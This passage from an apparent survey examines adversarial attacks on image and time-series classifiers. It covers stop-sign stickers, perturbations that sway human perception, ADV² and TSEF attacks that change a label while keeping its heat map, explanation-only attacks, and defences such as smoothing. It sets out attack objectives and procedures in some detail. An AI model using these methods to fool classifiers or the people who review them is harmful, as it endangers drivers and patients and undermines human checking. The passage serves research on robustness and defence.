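Memory can't explain all the failed attacks, though. The one car that stored nothing resisted every attack on its stop-sign detection, and the car that was deceived stored stop signs. The first car may simply have resisted because the stickers were computed on a public detector and did not work on a different one. The car tests also covered only hiding signs, so they do not show how often stickers could make these cars mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

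In the cars that Wang and colleagues tested, the system displays signs to a human driver, who can also look at the road. The setting is S1 only if the driver notices the error too late. Hiding a sign has an advantage over mislabeling it here, because it leaves no wrong label on the display for the driver to compare with the road. An attentive driver sees the contradiction if the display shows "45" at a stop sign.

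### When an investigator looks afterwards

The same failure falls under S2 once an engineer examines the recording and asks for explanations that the passengers never saw. The attacker must then account for the explanation as well.

An engineer will recognise the stop sign, so an attack is unlikely to deceive them about the label, but it could still deceive them about the cause of the model's mistake. If the heat map is brightest on the stickers, the engineer will suspect them at once. A map that highlights the middle of the sign, where a speed limit's digits would be, would suggest a more innocent cause and make this a supported misclassification (A.2.1). Even a map that highlights a tree could help the attacker by drawing attention away from the stickers.

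The formula used to design the stickers described above includes only the label, so any effect on the explanation is unintended. To control the explanation too, an attacker would need one set of stickers that produces a suitable heat map in every frame the engineer might check. The engineer can also test the stickers without relying on the explanation, by removing them and photographing the sign again. If the label returns to "stop", the stickers caused the mistake. But ordinary graffiti might have caused the same mistake, so the test does not prove intent, which is another advantage for the attacker of making the stickers look like graffiti.

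### Whether a perturbation can change what a person sees

People who look at the stop sign with stickers still see a stop sign, which contradicts the model's label. If a perturbation also changed h(x), the reviewer's own classification, the contradiction would disappear. Three studies have tested whether perturbations computed on neural networks change how people classify images.

| | Elsayed and colleagues | Veerabadran and colleagues, main experiments | Gaziv and colleagues |
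|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | about 390 in each of three experiments | 119 |
| Viewing time | 63 or 71 milliseconds | unlimited | 200 milliseconds |
| Task | choose one of two classes | choose which of two altered copies looks more like a class | choose one of nine classes |
| Largest perturbation | 32 or 40 of 255 steps per pixel value | 2 to 16 steps per pixel value | total length of 30, about 20 steps per value on average |
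| Main result | more errors, and a bias towards the chosen class | a small bias towards the chosen class | 60% chose the attacker's class, against 11% by chance |

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people each picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by flickering patterns that interrupt further processing in the brain. People then pressed a button to choose one of two classes, such as "cat" or "dog". The researchers computed the perturbations to deceive ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the edges of the picture as the human eye does. They reasoned that a perturbation that deceives many different networks is more likely to affect a person too.

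Any visible noise might cause people to misidentify a picture shown so briefly. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues also showed each picture with its perturbation flipped upside down. The flipped noise is equally strong but no longer lines up with the animal. People made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with it than with the flipped version.

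Another control left the correct answer out of the choices. People saw, for example, an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attacker's class significantly more often than half the time. Poor image quality alone would not favour one wrong answer over the other, so this result is the best evidence in the study that the perturbation carries information about the class. The bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

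The first experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) probably reports the same data as the earlier study, since its groups have the same number of participants as that study's. The average increase in errors, compared with the flipped perturbation, has a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points.

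Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much weaker perturbations. In one experiment, people saw two copies of a picture, such as an omelette, each altered towards a different class. The researchers asked which copy looked more like a cat, for example, and in other rounds asked about the other class. People's answers changed with the question, so they were not simply choosing the sharper or more distorted copy. With the weakest perturbation, 2 steps out of 255, they made the choice the attacker intended 52% of the time. A neural network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time.

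Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found a much larger effect in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, later published as *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. They used networks that had undergone *adversarial training*, which means learning from adversarial examples so that small perturbations change the label less easily. People saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine classes, including dog, frog, bird and crab. With the strongest perturbations in the main comparison, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original class. When the perturbation targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time.

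The effect on people depended on the kind of network used to compute the perturbation. Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect at the same size, and neither did simple blends with a picture of the target class. This is probably because adversarial training leaves a network with fewer weaknesses that invisible changes can exploit, so the perturbation has to add features closer to those that people use to recognise the class.

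These perturbations had a total length of 30, which is well below the typical distance of 130 between two natural images and is about the point at which random noise begins to affect people's accuracy. But Gaziv and colleagues also note that attack studies typically stay at 3 or below. A perturbation ten times that size is often visible, and they did not test whether people noticed it or found it suspicious.

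### A biased choice and a wrong perception

A result of 52% doesn't require anyone to have seen a cat in the omelette. It would occur if the perturbation determined the answer in 4 trials out of 100 and people guessed in the other 96. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this more directly by asking people to classify single altered pictures. People made relatively few errors, even with perturbations eight times as strong as the weakest. The bias is real and could matter to someone who wants to shift many uncertain choices slightly, but it would not make a reviewer who sees a panda agree with the label "gibbon".

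The brief-viewing experiment comes closer to showing that people misperceived the images, because some chose the wrong answer when the right one was available. But they had to choose an answer, and an uncertain person may press "dog" without having seen a dog.

Researchers have disagreed before about forced-choice experiments. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often anticipate the label a machine will give to an adversarial image, even one that looks like television static. A person can guess that a machine will call a pattern a robin without seeing a robin in it. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) controlled the choice of images and the available answers, and found that agreement between people and networks fell to near chance. They attributed much of the remaining agreement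 to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

The 60% result is harder to dismiss as guessing, because the wrong class was one of eight, the original class was also available, and the results changed little as viewing time varied from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Still, the nine buttons did not include "none of these" or "not sure", and the task recorded people's choices but not their confidence. Some of the 60% may have firmly seen a frog, while others saw a damaged dog with something frog-like about it. Letting people describe the picture in their own words would help separate these groups.

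People may also differ in which perturbations affect them. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that people disagree about images near a network's boundary between two classes. It reports that a small amount of data about people's choices was enough to align networks with these differences between people. If so, an attacker who knew how a particular reviewer classifies images might succeed more often than the averages suggest. Another follow-up, *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), studies brain activity, which is only indirect evidence about what a reviewer would say.

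None of the three experiments on people's choices used a printed sign that people and a car both had to read. Elsayed and colleagues fixed the distance between the viewer and the screen because it determines how the eye blurs the picture, but a driver's distance from a sign changes constantly. Even taken together, the sticker results and the perception results do not show that an attacker can deceive the car and the driver at the same time.

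### Has the true class changed?

If an altered picture of a dog looks like a frog to everyone, perhaps it now shows a frog. A model that labels it "frog" would then be right, and the picture would not be an adversarial example. The usual definition suggests this conclusion because it relies on people not noticing the perturbation to infer that the true class is unchanged. That inference fails when people see something different.

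Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake, whatever people think of it. They point out that if the definition required the model to disagree with people, adversarial examples for people would be impossible. Their definition still requires a way to tell a mistake from a correct reading of a changed picture, so they compare a person's answer after a brief look with their answer after a longer one. If a person calls a picture a snake after seeing it for 63 milliseconds but a spider after a proper look, the picture still shows a spider and the person was mistaken.

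This is a sensible test, but they applied it informally. They emailed 13 participants about a spider that many people had briefly taken for a snake, and invited readers to look at the pictures for other examples. Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit and found an error rate of 13.5%, compared with 8.9% for the flipped perturbation. Most pictures evidently kept their class, but the strong perturbations may have hidden details some people needed.

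The perturbations with the largest effect are also the most doubtful by this test. In the study by Gaziv and colleagues, the effect persisted when people viewed the pictures for longer, up to at least 800 milliseconds. When the researchers added perturbations to pictures of pure noise, people chose the target class 70% of the time. Noise contains no animal to mistake for another, so people must have been responding to features the perturbation added. The same may be true when the original picture shows a dog.

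Whether altering an image changes its class depends on what the label describes. If the label describes what the picture looks like, a picture of a dog that everyone sees as a frog after careful inspection has become a picture of a frog. If it describes the thing in front of the camera, the correct label is still "dog". Most decisions that matter depend on the second kind of label. Altering a scan doesn't change whether the patient is ill, and altering a road sign doesn't change whether there is a junction behind it. When the label describes such facts, an input can change what everyone sees and still be adversarial.

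That possibility adds a case to the framework. Human error confirmation requires a reviewer who is already wrong, but an attack that changes perception could start with a model and a reviewer who are both right and lead both to the same wrong answer, so that f(x) = h(x) ≠ y. The reviewer would then see nothing inconsistent on the screen, and exposing the error would require evidence from outside the image, such as a biopsy or a map of the junction.

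## A wrong label with an unchanged heat map

A doctor looking at a scan usually has more time than a driver approaching a junction, and can check the heat map before accepting the label. The doctor may therefore notice an ordinary adversarial attack, which tends to change the map as well as the label. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack, ADV², that produced the wrong label and kept the map as it was on almost every image tested. If the reviewer agrees with the original map, the result is type A.3, a wrong label accompanied by a map that matches the reviewer's own reasons.

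### How ADV² works

The attacker chooses a wrong label y′ and a target heat map m, then solves

minimise L_pred(x, y′) + λ · L_expl(x, m), where no pixel value may move by more than ε

This loss has the same two parts as the one Vadillo and colleagues later used for their illustrations, and λ again sets the weight of the explanation. L_pred is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for y′, and L_expl is the squared Euclidean distance between the system's map for x and the target map m. To leave the explanation unchanged, the attacker uses the original image's map as m.

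At each of many small steps, the solver calculates which way to change each pixel to lower the combined loss, moves every pixel slightly in that direction, and pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit. The ordinary attack used for comparison, projected gradient descent (PGD), is the same procedure without the explanation term. Its limit was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale of an image file. Zhang and colleagues found it more efficient to run PGD first and add the explanation term once the image was close to the wrong label.

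Each step requires calculating how the heat map will change when the image changes, which is hard for some explanation methods. The networks in the study are built from linear pieces, so a plain gradient map stays constant within each piece and gives the solver no direction. The researchers replaced the sharp corners between pieces with smooth curves while they computed the attack. MASK, another explanation method, runs a separate search for every image, so the solver has to alternate between updating the map and updating the image.

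### What the tests measured

The researchers tested ADV² on two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. For each classifier, they took 1,000 photographs that it labelled correctly and picked a random wrong label as the target for each photograph. The attack was white-box, with full access to both the classifier and the explanation method. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, on which the ordinary attack always produced the target label. The distances are average differences per pixel between the heat maps before and after the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1.

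| Explanation method | What a bright area means | ADV² success | Map distance, ordinary attack | Map distance, ADV² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the label's probability is sensitive to these pixels | 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CAM | features that count towards the label are active here | 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| MASK | replacing this area with noise lowers the label's probability | 98% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
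| RTS | a second network predicts that the label depends on this area | 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 |

On DenseNet-169, the success rates were between 96% and 100%. The model's average confidence in the wrong label was at least 0.98 throughout, so keeping the heat map unchanged weakened the attack very little.

The gradient map improved least. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it is hard for an attack to use gradients to change the label while keeping those same gradients unchanged.

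They also measured the maps' overlap by dividing the area that both highlight by the area that at least one highlights. They counted a map as plausible if this score was above 0.5, a threshold borrowed from object detection, and every method's average passed. But two highlighted areas of equal size reach 0.5 when they share only two-thirds of their surface. A map could therefore pass with a third of its highlighted area in the wrong place, which a reviewer might well notice. RTS scored above 0.9, which is much stronger evidence that its maps would look plausible to a reviewer.

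Zhang and colleagues call the maps "perceptually indistinguishable" from the originals, but they report no test with people, such as showing reviewers a wrong label beside one of these maps and asking whether they would accept it.

I expect that many of the photographs would not deceive a reviewer, because the wrong labels were random. A picture of a dog could be labelled a tractor, and the reviewer would notice the error even if the map correctly highlighted the dog's face. The attack could more plausibly work in a second test, which used photographs of skin lesions. The classifier distinguished seven diseases and had done well in a 2018 competition. With ADV², the average overlap with the original map was above 0.62 for all four explanation methods. Most of the seven diagnoses presumably depend on the appearance of the lesion itself, so a map that highlights the lesion supports the wrong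 diagnosis about as well as the right one. This is the ambiguous explanation that makes A.3 dangerous, and here the attacker gets it without designing it. A dermatologist might still reject the diagnosis.

The researchers also tested *feature squeezing*, a detector that needs no reviewer. It simplifies an image, for example by smoothing it, and flags the image if the label changes. With one kind of smoothing, it caught 97.3% of the ordinary attacks and about 99% of the ADV² attacks. After the researchers redesigned ADV² to evade this detector, the same smoothing caught only 16.5% of the attacks on MASK and 3.4% of those on RTS, and the heat maps stayed almost as close to the originals as before.

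### The gap between prediction and explanation

An attacker can reverse a classifier's decision without changing the heat map that explains it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a *prediction-interpretation gap*, meaning that the heat map describes only part of what the classifier does, so an attacker can change the rest.

To test this, the researchers replaced the original map with targets unrelated to the image. In one experiment, the target was a rectangle or circle at a random position. The attack still produced the chosen label in 99% to 100% of cases, and the maps moved close to the random shape. With CAM, the average distance to the random shape was 0.04, compared with 0.50 to the original map. In another experiment, the target was the map of a photograph from a third class, and the attack always produced the chosen label.

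The algorithm in these experiments can produce several of the framework's types, depending on the target map. If the target is the original map, the attack aims at A.3. A random patch will usually give a total mismatch (A.2.2), and a map taken from an image of a real gibbon could give a supported misclassification (A.2.1) if it happened to fit the panda photograph.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gap arises because each explanation method captures one aspect of the network. The gradient map reflects how the output responds to tiny changes, MASK shows what happens when parts of the image disappear, and CAM shows the activity in a late layer. An attacker has to keep the network's behaviour steady only in the respect that the chosen method measures.

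If so, an attack designed for one method should disturb the others, and mostly it did. When the researchers computed an attack against MASK and then explained the same images with RTS, the RTS maps were 0.74 away from the originals, compared with 0.22 for an ordinary attack that ignored explanations. They conclude that attacks transfer poorly between methods. However, attacks on CAM partly carried over, moving the MASK maps by 0.18 and the RTS maps by 0.13, compared with 0.28 and 0.22 for the ordinary attack. A second explanation method therefore gives some protection, but how much depends on which two methods the system combines.

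### When the map has to change

For some heat maps, arithmetic limits what the attacker can preserve. For example, suppose a model has three inputs, a, b and c, and computes the score 2a − b + c. It outputs "panda" if the score is positive and "gibbon" if it is negative. The attacker changes each input by 0.1.

| | a | b | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map, before and after | 2 | −1 | 1 | |
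| Original input | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Altered input | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Gradient times input, original | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Gradient times input, altered | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Change in gradient times input | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The label has changed from "panda" to "gibbon", but the gradient map has stayed the same. Multiplying each weight by its input gives a map of contributions instead. These change by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to the 0.4 change in the score.

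The match follows from the fact that these contributions add up to the score. Write s(x) for the score and aᵢ(x) for the contribution of input i. If the contributions sum to s(x) for every x, then

Σᵢ |aᵢ(x₀) − aᵢ(x)| ≥ |s(x₀) − s(x)|

Increases and decreases both add to the left side but can cancel out on the right, so the left side is never smaller than the right. The two sides are equal when no contributions move in opposite directions, as in the example.

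The limit covers CAM, maps based on Shapley values, and *integrated gradients*, which average the gradient along a path from a neutral picture, such as a black one, to the input. It does not apply to plain gradients, MASK or RTS, whose values need not add up to the score. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of the limit for integrated gradients with two classes, but warn that the change it requires may be smaller than the change an attacker can tolerate. For example, if the positive contributions add up to 105 and the negative ones to −95, the score is 10. An attack that brings the score down to zero has to change the contributions by at least 10, which is only 5% of their total magnitude of 200.

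Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, extended the argument to models with many classes. Such a model computes a separate score for every class, and the explanation method can draw a separate map for each one. They average the total change in two maps, one for the true class y and one for the wrong label y′, and show that

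½ (change in the map for y + change in the map for y′) ≥ ½ (s_y(x₀) − s_y′(x₀))

The right-hand side is half the true class's lead in the original image. Suppose the panda score was 10 and the gibbon score 4. For "gibbon" to win, the panda score must fall, the gibbon score must rise, or both, by a combined total of at least 6. Each map must change by at least as much as its class's score does, so the two maps together must also change by at least 6. The inequality doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation, so it holds for stronger attacks too.

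The researchers tested this with joint attacks that tried to keep the maps as similar as possible. The two maps still changed a lot, even when the researchers allowed bigger perturbations. Preserving only the map for the true class looked easy, but the change had moved to the map for the wrong label, which then resembled its original even less than after an ordinary attack.

How the distance is measured also matters. If a total change of T is spread evenly over n pixels, its Euclidean length is only T/√n, or a hundredth of T for 10,000 pixels. Boopathy and colleagues therefore add up the absolute changes. ADV² minimises the squared Euclidean distance, which gives little weight to a change spread thinly and evenly over many pixels.

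### How the display hides the change

Reviewers seldom see what the inequality describes. Most systems show only the map for the predicted class, so the reviewer sees the panda map before the attack and the gibbon map after it. The limit does not apply to the difference between maps for different classes. The following invented numbers, for an image with three regions, show what can happen.

| | Panda map | Gibbon map | What the reviewer sees |
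|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 6, 3, 1 (score 10) | 1, 1, 2 (score 4) | "panda" with 6, 3, 1 |
| Altered image | 2, 2, 1 (score 5) | 6, 3, 1 (score 10) | "gibbon" with 6, 3, 1 |

The panda map changes by 5 and the gibbon map by 8, for a total of 13, well above the 6 that the limit requires. The reviewer sees the same map both times. Zhang and colleagues define their maps as explanations of the predicted label, so the ADV² results are compatible with this kind of exchange.

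Rescaling can hide a change even in the map for a single class. Programs often divide a map by its largest value so that the brightest point always has the same colour. Boopathy and colleagues, for example, scale the maps in their own illustration this way. Suppose an attack halves every contribution to "panda", from 6, 3 and 1 to 3, 1.5 and 0.5. The score is the sum of the contributions, so it falls from 10 to 5. After rescaling, however, the maps from before and after the attack have the same values: 1, 0.5 and 0.17.

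A system could show both maps at their true scale, but the reviewer would still need to compare them with the maps of the unaltered image. Anyone who has that image can detect the attack more simply by comparing the two files, so I think the limit is more useful to people who train models than to people who review their answers.

### Heartbeats and other time series

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, applied the joint attack to time series such as heart traces and motion-sensor readings. For this kind of data, the heat map marks moments instead of pixels, and a convincing one usually highlights a single short stretch. An ordinary attack slightly changes every point. They prove, under some assumptions about how the explanation responds, that one step of this attack adds importance outside the relevant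 stretch in proportion to the number of points there. A map concentrated on one event then spreads over the whole recording. The proof covers a single step of an attack that ignores the explanation, so it doesn't show that a joint attack of the older kind must fail.

Their own attack, TSEF, first finds a few connected stretches that strongly influence both the label and the map. It then alters the trends and rhythms only within those stretches. Like ADV², it is a white-box attack.

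The clearest results come from LOWVAR, an artificial data set in which the researchers know what defines each class. Every series has two sensors, and a short, unusually steady stretch on one of them determines the class. The table uses TIMEX++, an explanation method designed for time series. Agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if the map ranks every point of the reference above every other point.

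| What the map should match | Attack | Success | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stretch that defines the true class | ordinary (PGD) | 84.6% | 0.258 |
| | ADV², adapted | 79.5% | 0.617 |
| | TSEF | 84.8% | 0.845 |
| The model's original explanation | ordinary (PGD) | 85.7% | 0.254 |
| | ADV², adapted | 85.8% | 0.625 |
| | TSEF | 88.4% | 0.834 |

The first three rows use the known answer as the reference, which a real attacker would rarely have. The last three show directly how much the map changed, and the results are similar. TSEF changes the label at least as often as the ordinary attack and keeps the explanation far closer to the original.

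Random noise of the same size changed the label to the chosen class in only 1.4% of cases, and the resulting maps scored 0.786 for agreement with the defining stretch. TSEF's maps scored higher, even though the label was wrong. A reviewer who treats a clean, well-placed map as a sign that the model is working would therefore trust the attacked series slightly more than those with only random noise.

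But the original reasons may not fit the new label, even when agreement with them is high. LOWVAR has four classes, two defined by the first sensor and two by the second, and the researchers picked the wrong label at random from the other three. So in about two-thirds of the attempts, the new label was for a class defined by the other sensor. In those cases, a reviewer who knew the rule would see a map that highlights the wrong sensor. Agreement scores cannot distinguish these plain A.3 attacks from the ambiguous ones.

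Heart traces (ECGs) are a more worrying case. Two of the diagnoses in the ECG data are left and right bundle branch block, which are faults in how the electrical signal spreads through the heart. Both depend mainly on the same part of each beat, the QRS complex. If an attack changes the model's diagnosis from one to the other, a heat map that highlights the QRS complex fits either diagnosis. On this data set, though, TSEF had a smaller advantage over the ordinary attack. It succeeded in 95.1% of cases with an agreement of 0.713, compared with 94.6% and 0.639 for the ordinary attack.

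Results on other data varied more. When the attack tried to make the model miss epileptic seizures in brain recordings, with the model's original TIMEX++ explanation as the reference, the label changed in only about 19% of cases. Agreement was also lower for integrated gradients than for TIMEX++, at 0.545 on LOWVAR with the known answer as the reference. The sum limit could be part of the reason, but integrated gradients may also fit these data worse. The method also agreed less with the defining stretch than TIMEX++ did when the researchers added random noise to the points the explanation ranked highest, and this noise rarely changed the label.

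TSEF can change any point by up to a tenth of the range of the series, which is half a centimetre on a heart trace printed five centimetres high. The researchers call such a change small, but they don't report testing whether people notice it or whether a clinician would accept the resulting label and map.

### Attackers who cannot see inside the model

An attacker who lacks access to the model's internals can use a substitute model, as with ordinary attacks. Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023) did this in *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* by training a student model to imitate the target. Their attack also computes one perturbation for a whole class. In one example, it causes dogs to be labelled as geese but leaves a wolf and a tractor correctly labelled, so that the system seems to work normally on everything else. They report an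 average success rate of 74% across their experiments and conclude that the attack also works in the black-box setting.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested transfer between two separately trained systems on LOWVAR. An attack designed on a system with TIMEX changed the label in 67.7% of cases on a system with TIMEX++, compared with 84.8% for a direct attack. The explanation's agreement with the defining stretch fell by half, from 0.845 to 0.422, but was still higher than the 0.256 for a transferred ordinary attack. The wrong label seems to transfer to an unfamiliar system better than the explanation does, which fits the poor transfer between explanation methods in the ADV² tests. The researchers say this is evidence of transfer and not a full black-box attack.

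### Defences

Since an attack on one explanation method usually disturbs the explanations from others, Zhang and colleagues propose showing several at once. They did not build such a system, and they name two difficulties. Explanation methods often disagree even when nobody has attacked them, so a reviewer needs a way to tell a suspicious disagreement from a normal one. An attacker who knows which methods the system uses can also add a term for each one to the loss. The sums above are a reason to at least choose methods that constrain the attacker in different ways, for example one whose values add up to the score and one that removes parts of the image.

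Their other proposal, *adversarial interpretation distillation*, generates ADV² examples while training the explanation method and rewards the method for giving them maps that differ from the originals. They tried it on RTS, which is itself a trained network. ADV² could no longer reproduce the original map, and the maps for unaltered images stayed almost the same. The retrained RTS also responded more strongly when random noise caused the classifier to make mistakes. This is encouraging, but it covers only one explanation method, and reviewers rarely have the original map for comparison.

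Boopathy and colleagues try to prevent the wrong label, whereas the distillation defence accepts it and tries to make the map reveal it. Their approach therefore doesn't rely on the reviewer to notice an error. They train the classifier so that small perturbations can hardly change the maps for the true class and its rivals. By their inequality, the label cannot change if the average change in the two maps stays below half of the true class's lead. They report that models trained this way resist large perturbations better than adversarially trained models.

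## A right label with a wrong explanation

Suppose a model correctly labels a tissue image "malignant", and the doctor uses the heat map to decide where to take a biopsy. If an attacker moves the bright area to healthy tissue without changing the label, checking the diagnosis won't reveal the attack. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou gave this as one reason to worry about attacks that target only the explanation in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017). They showed on ordinary photographs that such attacks work.

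### The first attacks

Ghorbani and colleagues looked for the perturbation δ that would

maximise D(A_f(x₀), A_f(x₀ + δ)) subject to f(x₀ + δ) = f(x₀), where no pixel value may move by more than ε

D measures how much two heat maps differ. The attack changes the image in 300 small steps, each in a direction that increases D. It then discards the resulting images whose label changed and, from the rest, keeps the one whose heat map changed most.

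The researchers tried different versions of D. One lowers the importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third raises the importance of a region the attacker picks. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they picked a cloud above it. The label stayed "trailer truck", but the bright part of the map moved to the cloud.

They tested the first two versions on 512 photographs that the image classifier SqueezeNet labelled correctly. The explanation methods were the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces the score back through the network relative to a reference image. The attacks never changed the label and hardly changed the model's confidence. To measure the effect on the maps, the researchers counted how many of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000 after the attack.

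When Ghorbani and colleagues added random noise by moving every pixel value up or down by 8 steps, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000, although the attacks reduced the overlap much further. But neighbouring pixels can swap places in the ranking without visibly changing the map, and they found that noise left the overall shape of the maps mostly intact. The shift in the centre of mass corresponded best to what they could see, so it is probably the more useful measure for a reviewer. Integrated gradients were the hardest to attack on every measure.

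A perturbation can also change explanations that use training examples. In one test, a model correctly labelled a sunflower, and the training pictures that most influenced that answer showed sunflowers and yellow petals. After the perturbation, the model was more confident in that label, but the most influential pictures showed pink and red roses.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and dictated the whole map. Their attack solves

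minimise ‖A_f(x) − m‖² + γ‖p(x) − p(x₀)‖²

where m is the target map, p(x) is the list of the model's probabilities for all classes, and γ sets the weight of the second term. That term asks for more than an unchanged label, because the model's confidence and its second choice have to stay about the same as well.

For each of six explanation methods, the researchers ran the attack on 100 randomly chosen photographs, using the map of another random photograph as the target. In one example, a picture of a dog receives the heat map of a cat. In another, the heat map spells out a sentence saying that it has been manipulated. The label never changed, and the median change in the probabilities was around 0.001. The new maps closely resembled their targets by three measures of similarity (mean squared error, correlation, and SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows).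 The altered photographs were also very close to the originals. The attack worked on three other networks too.

The arithmetic that limits attacks on the label does not help here, because the minimum change it requires in the map is zero when the score stays the same.

### Why a small step can turn the map

The heat map is the gradient of the model's score. If we picture the score as the height of a landscape, the gradient at any point is perpendicular to the contour line of equal score and points uphill. An attacker who moves along a contour keeps the score unchanged. The gradient also keeps its direction while the contour is straight, but where the contour bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient and so changes the heat map.

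For example, a model might score a picture with only two pixels, a and b, by whichever value is larger. A standard neural network can compute this score exactly as b + max(0, a − b).

| | a | b | Score | Gradient map (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1, 0 |
| Altered picture | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0, 1 |

Each pixel has changed by 0.01 and the score is the same, but all the importance has moved from a to b. The contour for a score of 0.51 consists of two straight lines that meet at a right angle, and the attacker has moved the picture around the corner from one line to the other. If the original values had been 0.9 and 0.1, a step of this size would not have changed the map. A picture is more vulnerable the closer it lies to a corner, and large networks have many corners.

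The explanation method works correctly in this example. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the map accurately describes the network's sensitivity at both inputs, and that this sensitivity changes abruptly between them.

Dombrowski and colleagues turned this picture into a theorem about networks without sharp corners. If the gradient map is rescaled to length 1, then

change in the map ≤ λ · d

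where d is the distance travelled along the contour and λ is the sharpest curvature in the neighbourhood. On a circular contour with a radius of 0.01, a move of 0.016 turns the gradient by about 90 degrees. On a circle with a radius of 1, the same move turns it by less than one degree. The theorem gives only an upper limit. It proves that a gently curved network protects its gradient maps, but not that an attacker can always exploit a sharply curved one. It also covers only the gradient method, though the experiments suggest that something similar holds for the others.

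Ghorbani and colleagues also argue that the number of pixels matters because many tiny changes add up, much as they do in attacks on the label. Their simplest worked case supports this less well than it seems to. In it, a perturbation multiplies every pixel's sensitivity by the same factor, but the researchers rescaled their maps so that the values always added up to one, which would cancel that change. They also found that small images were harder to attack than large ones, which fits the argument, but they used a different network for the small images.

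They also found that, in a deep network, the direction that changes the map fastest can be at right angles to the direction that changes the score fastest. This helps explain why the label stays the same, because an attacker can change the map without changing the score much.

### Smoothing, averaging and what they cost

If sharp corners cause the problem, rounding them off should help. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each corner in the network with a smooth curve whose sharpness depends on a number β. They use the smoothed network only to compute the explanation, and the original network still chooses the label. The upper limit on how much the explanation map can change is proportional to β, so a smaller β gives more protection.

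| Corner | Map at (0.51, 0.50) | Map at (0.50, 0.51) | Map at (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sharp | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| β = 100 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.27, 0.73 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| β = 10 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| β = 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69, 0.31 |

With β = 10, the attack hardly changes the map. The last column shows the effect of too much smoothing. At (0.9, 0.1), a small change to b has no effect on the real score, yet with β = 1 the smoothed map gives b almost a third of the importance. The map then describes a smoother network than the one that produced the label. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of about 1 worked well in practice, although the right value depends on the size of the network's weights.

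*SmoothGrad* has a similar effect without changing the network. It adds random noise to several copies of the picture and averages their maps. Near the corner, roughly half the copies land on each side, so the original and altered pictures get almost the same average map. For a network with a single layer, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that averaging over an unlimited number of copies with the right kind of noise is identical to smoothing the corners. But SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, one for each noisy copy, whereas the smoothed network needs only one pass.

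When the researchers smoothed the explanation maps of pictures they had already attacked, the original maps reappeared. An attacker who knows about this defence can target the smoothed map instead. This was much less effective than attacking an unprotected map, and the perturbations were about as visible as before or slightly more so.

Another defence averages the maps of several explanation methods. If an attack changes only one map out of four, the average moves a quarter as far as that map. Baniecki and Biecek show an example in which the average stayed close to the original, but they also describe attacks on one gradient-based method that carry over to others. Averaging also hides any disagreement between the methods that could have warned the reviewer.

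Developers can also penalise curvature during training. The label and the explanation map then come from the same smooth network, so the map explains the model that produced the label. According to Baniecki and Biecek, getting stronger protection with this kind of training requires more computation.

### An attack that needs only labels and maps

The attacks by Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. require the model's gradients. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) assumes an attacker who can only submit images and receive the model's probabilities and heat maps. The paper presents this as a departure from earlier attacks, although Baniecki and Biecek had already listed two black-box attacks on image explanations. Those two search for a perturbation over many rounds, while EXIAA builds it in one step.

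Suppose the model labels a photograph "dog" and its second choice is "cat". The attacker finds the cat picture that the model classifies with the most confidence, gets its heat map, and selects the colour values that counted most towards "cat". The attacker then blends those values faintly into the dog photograph at the same positions. With a blending weight of 6%, a value of 100 in the dog picture and 200 in the cat picture becomes 106. The blending takes a single step, but finding the best cat picture requires running the model on many of them first.

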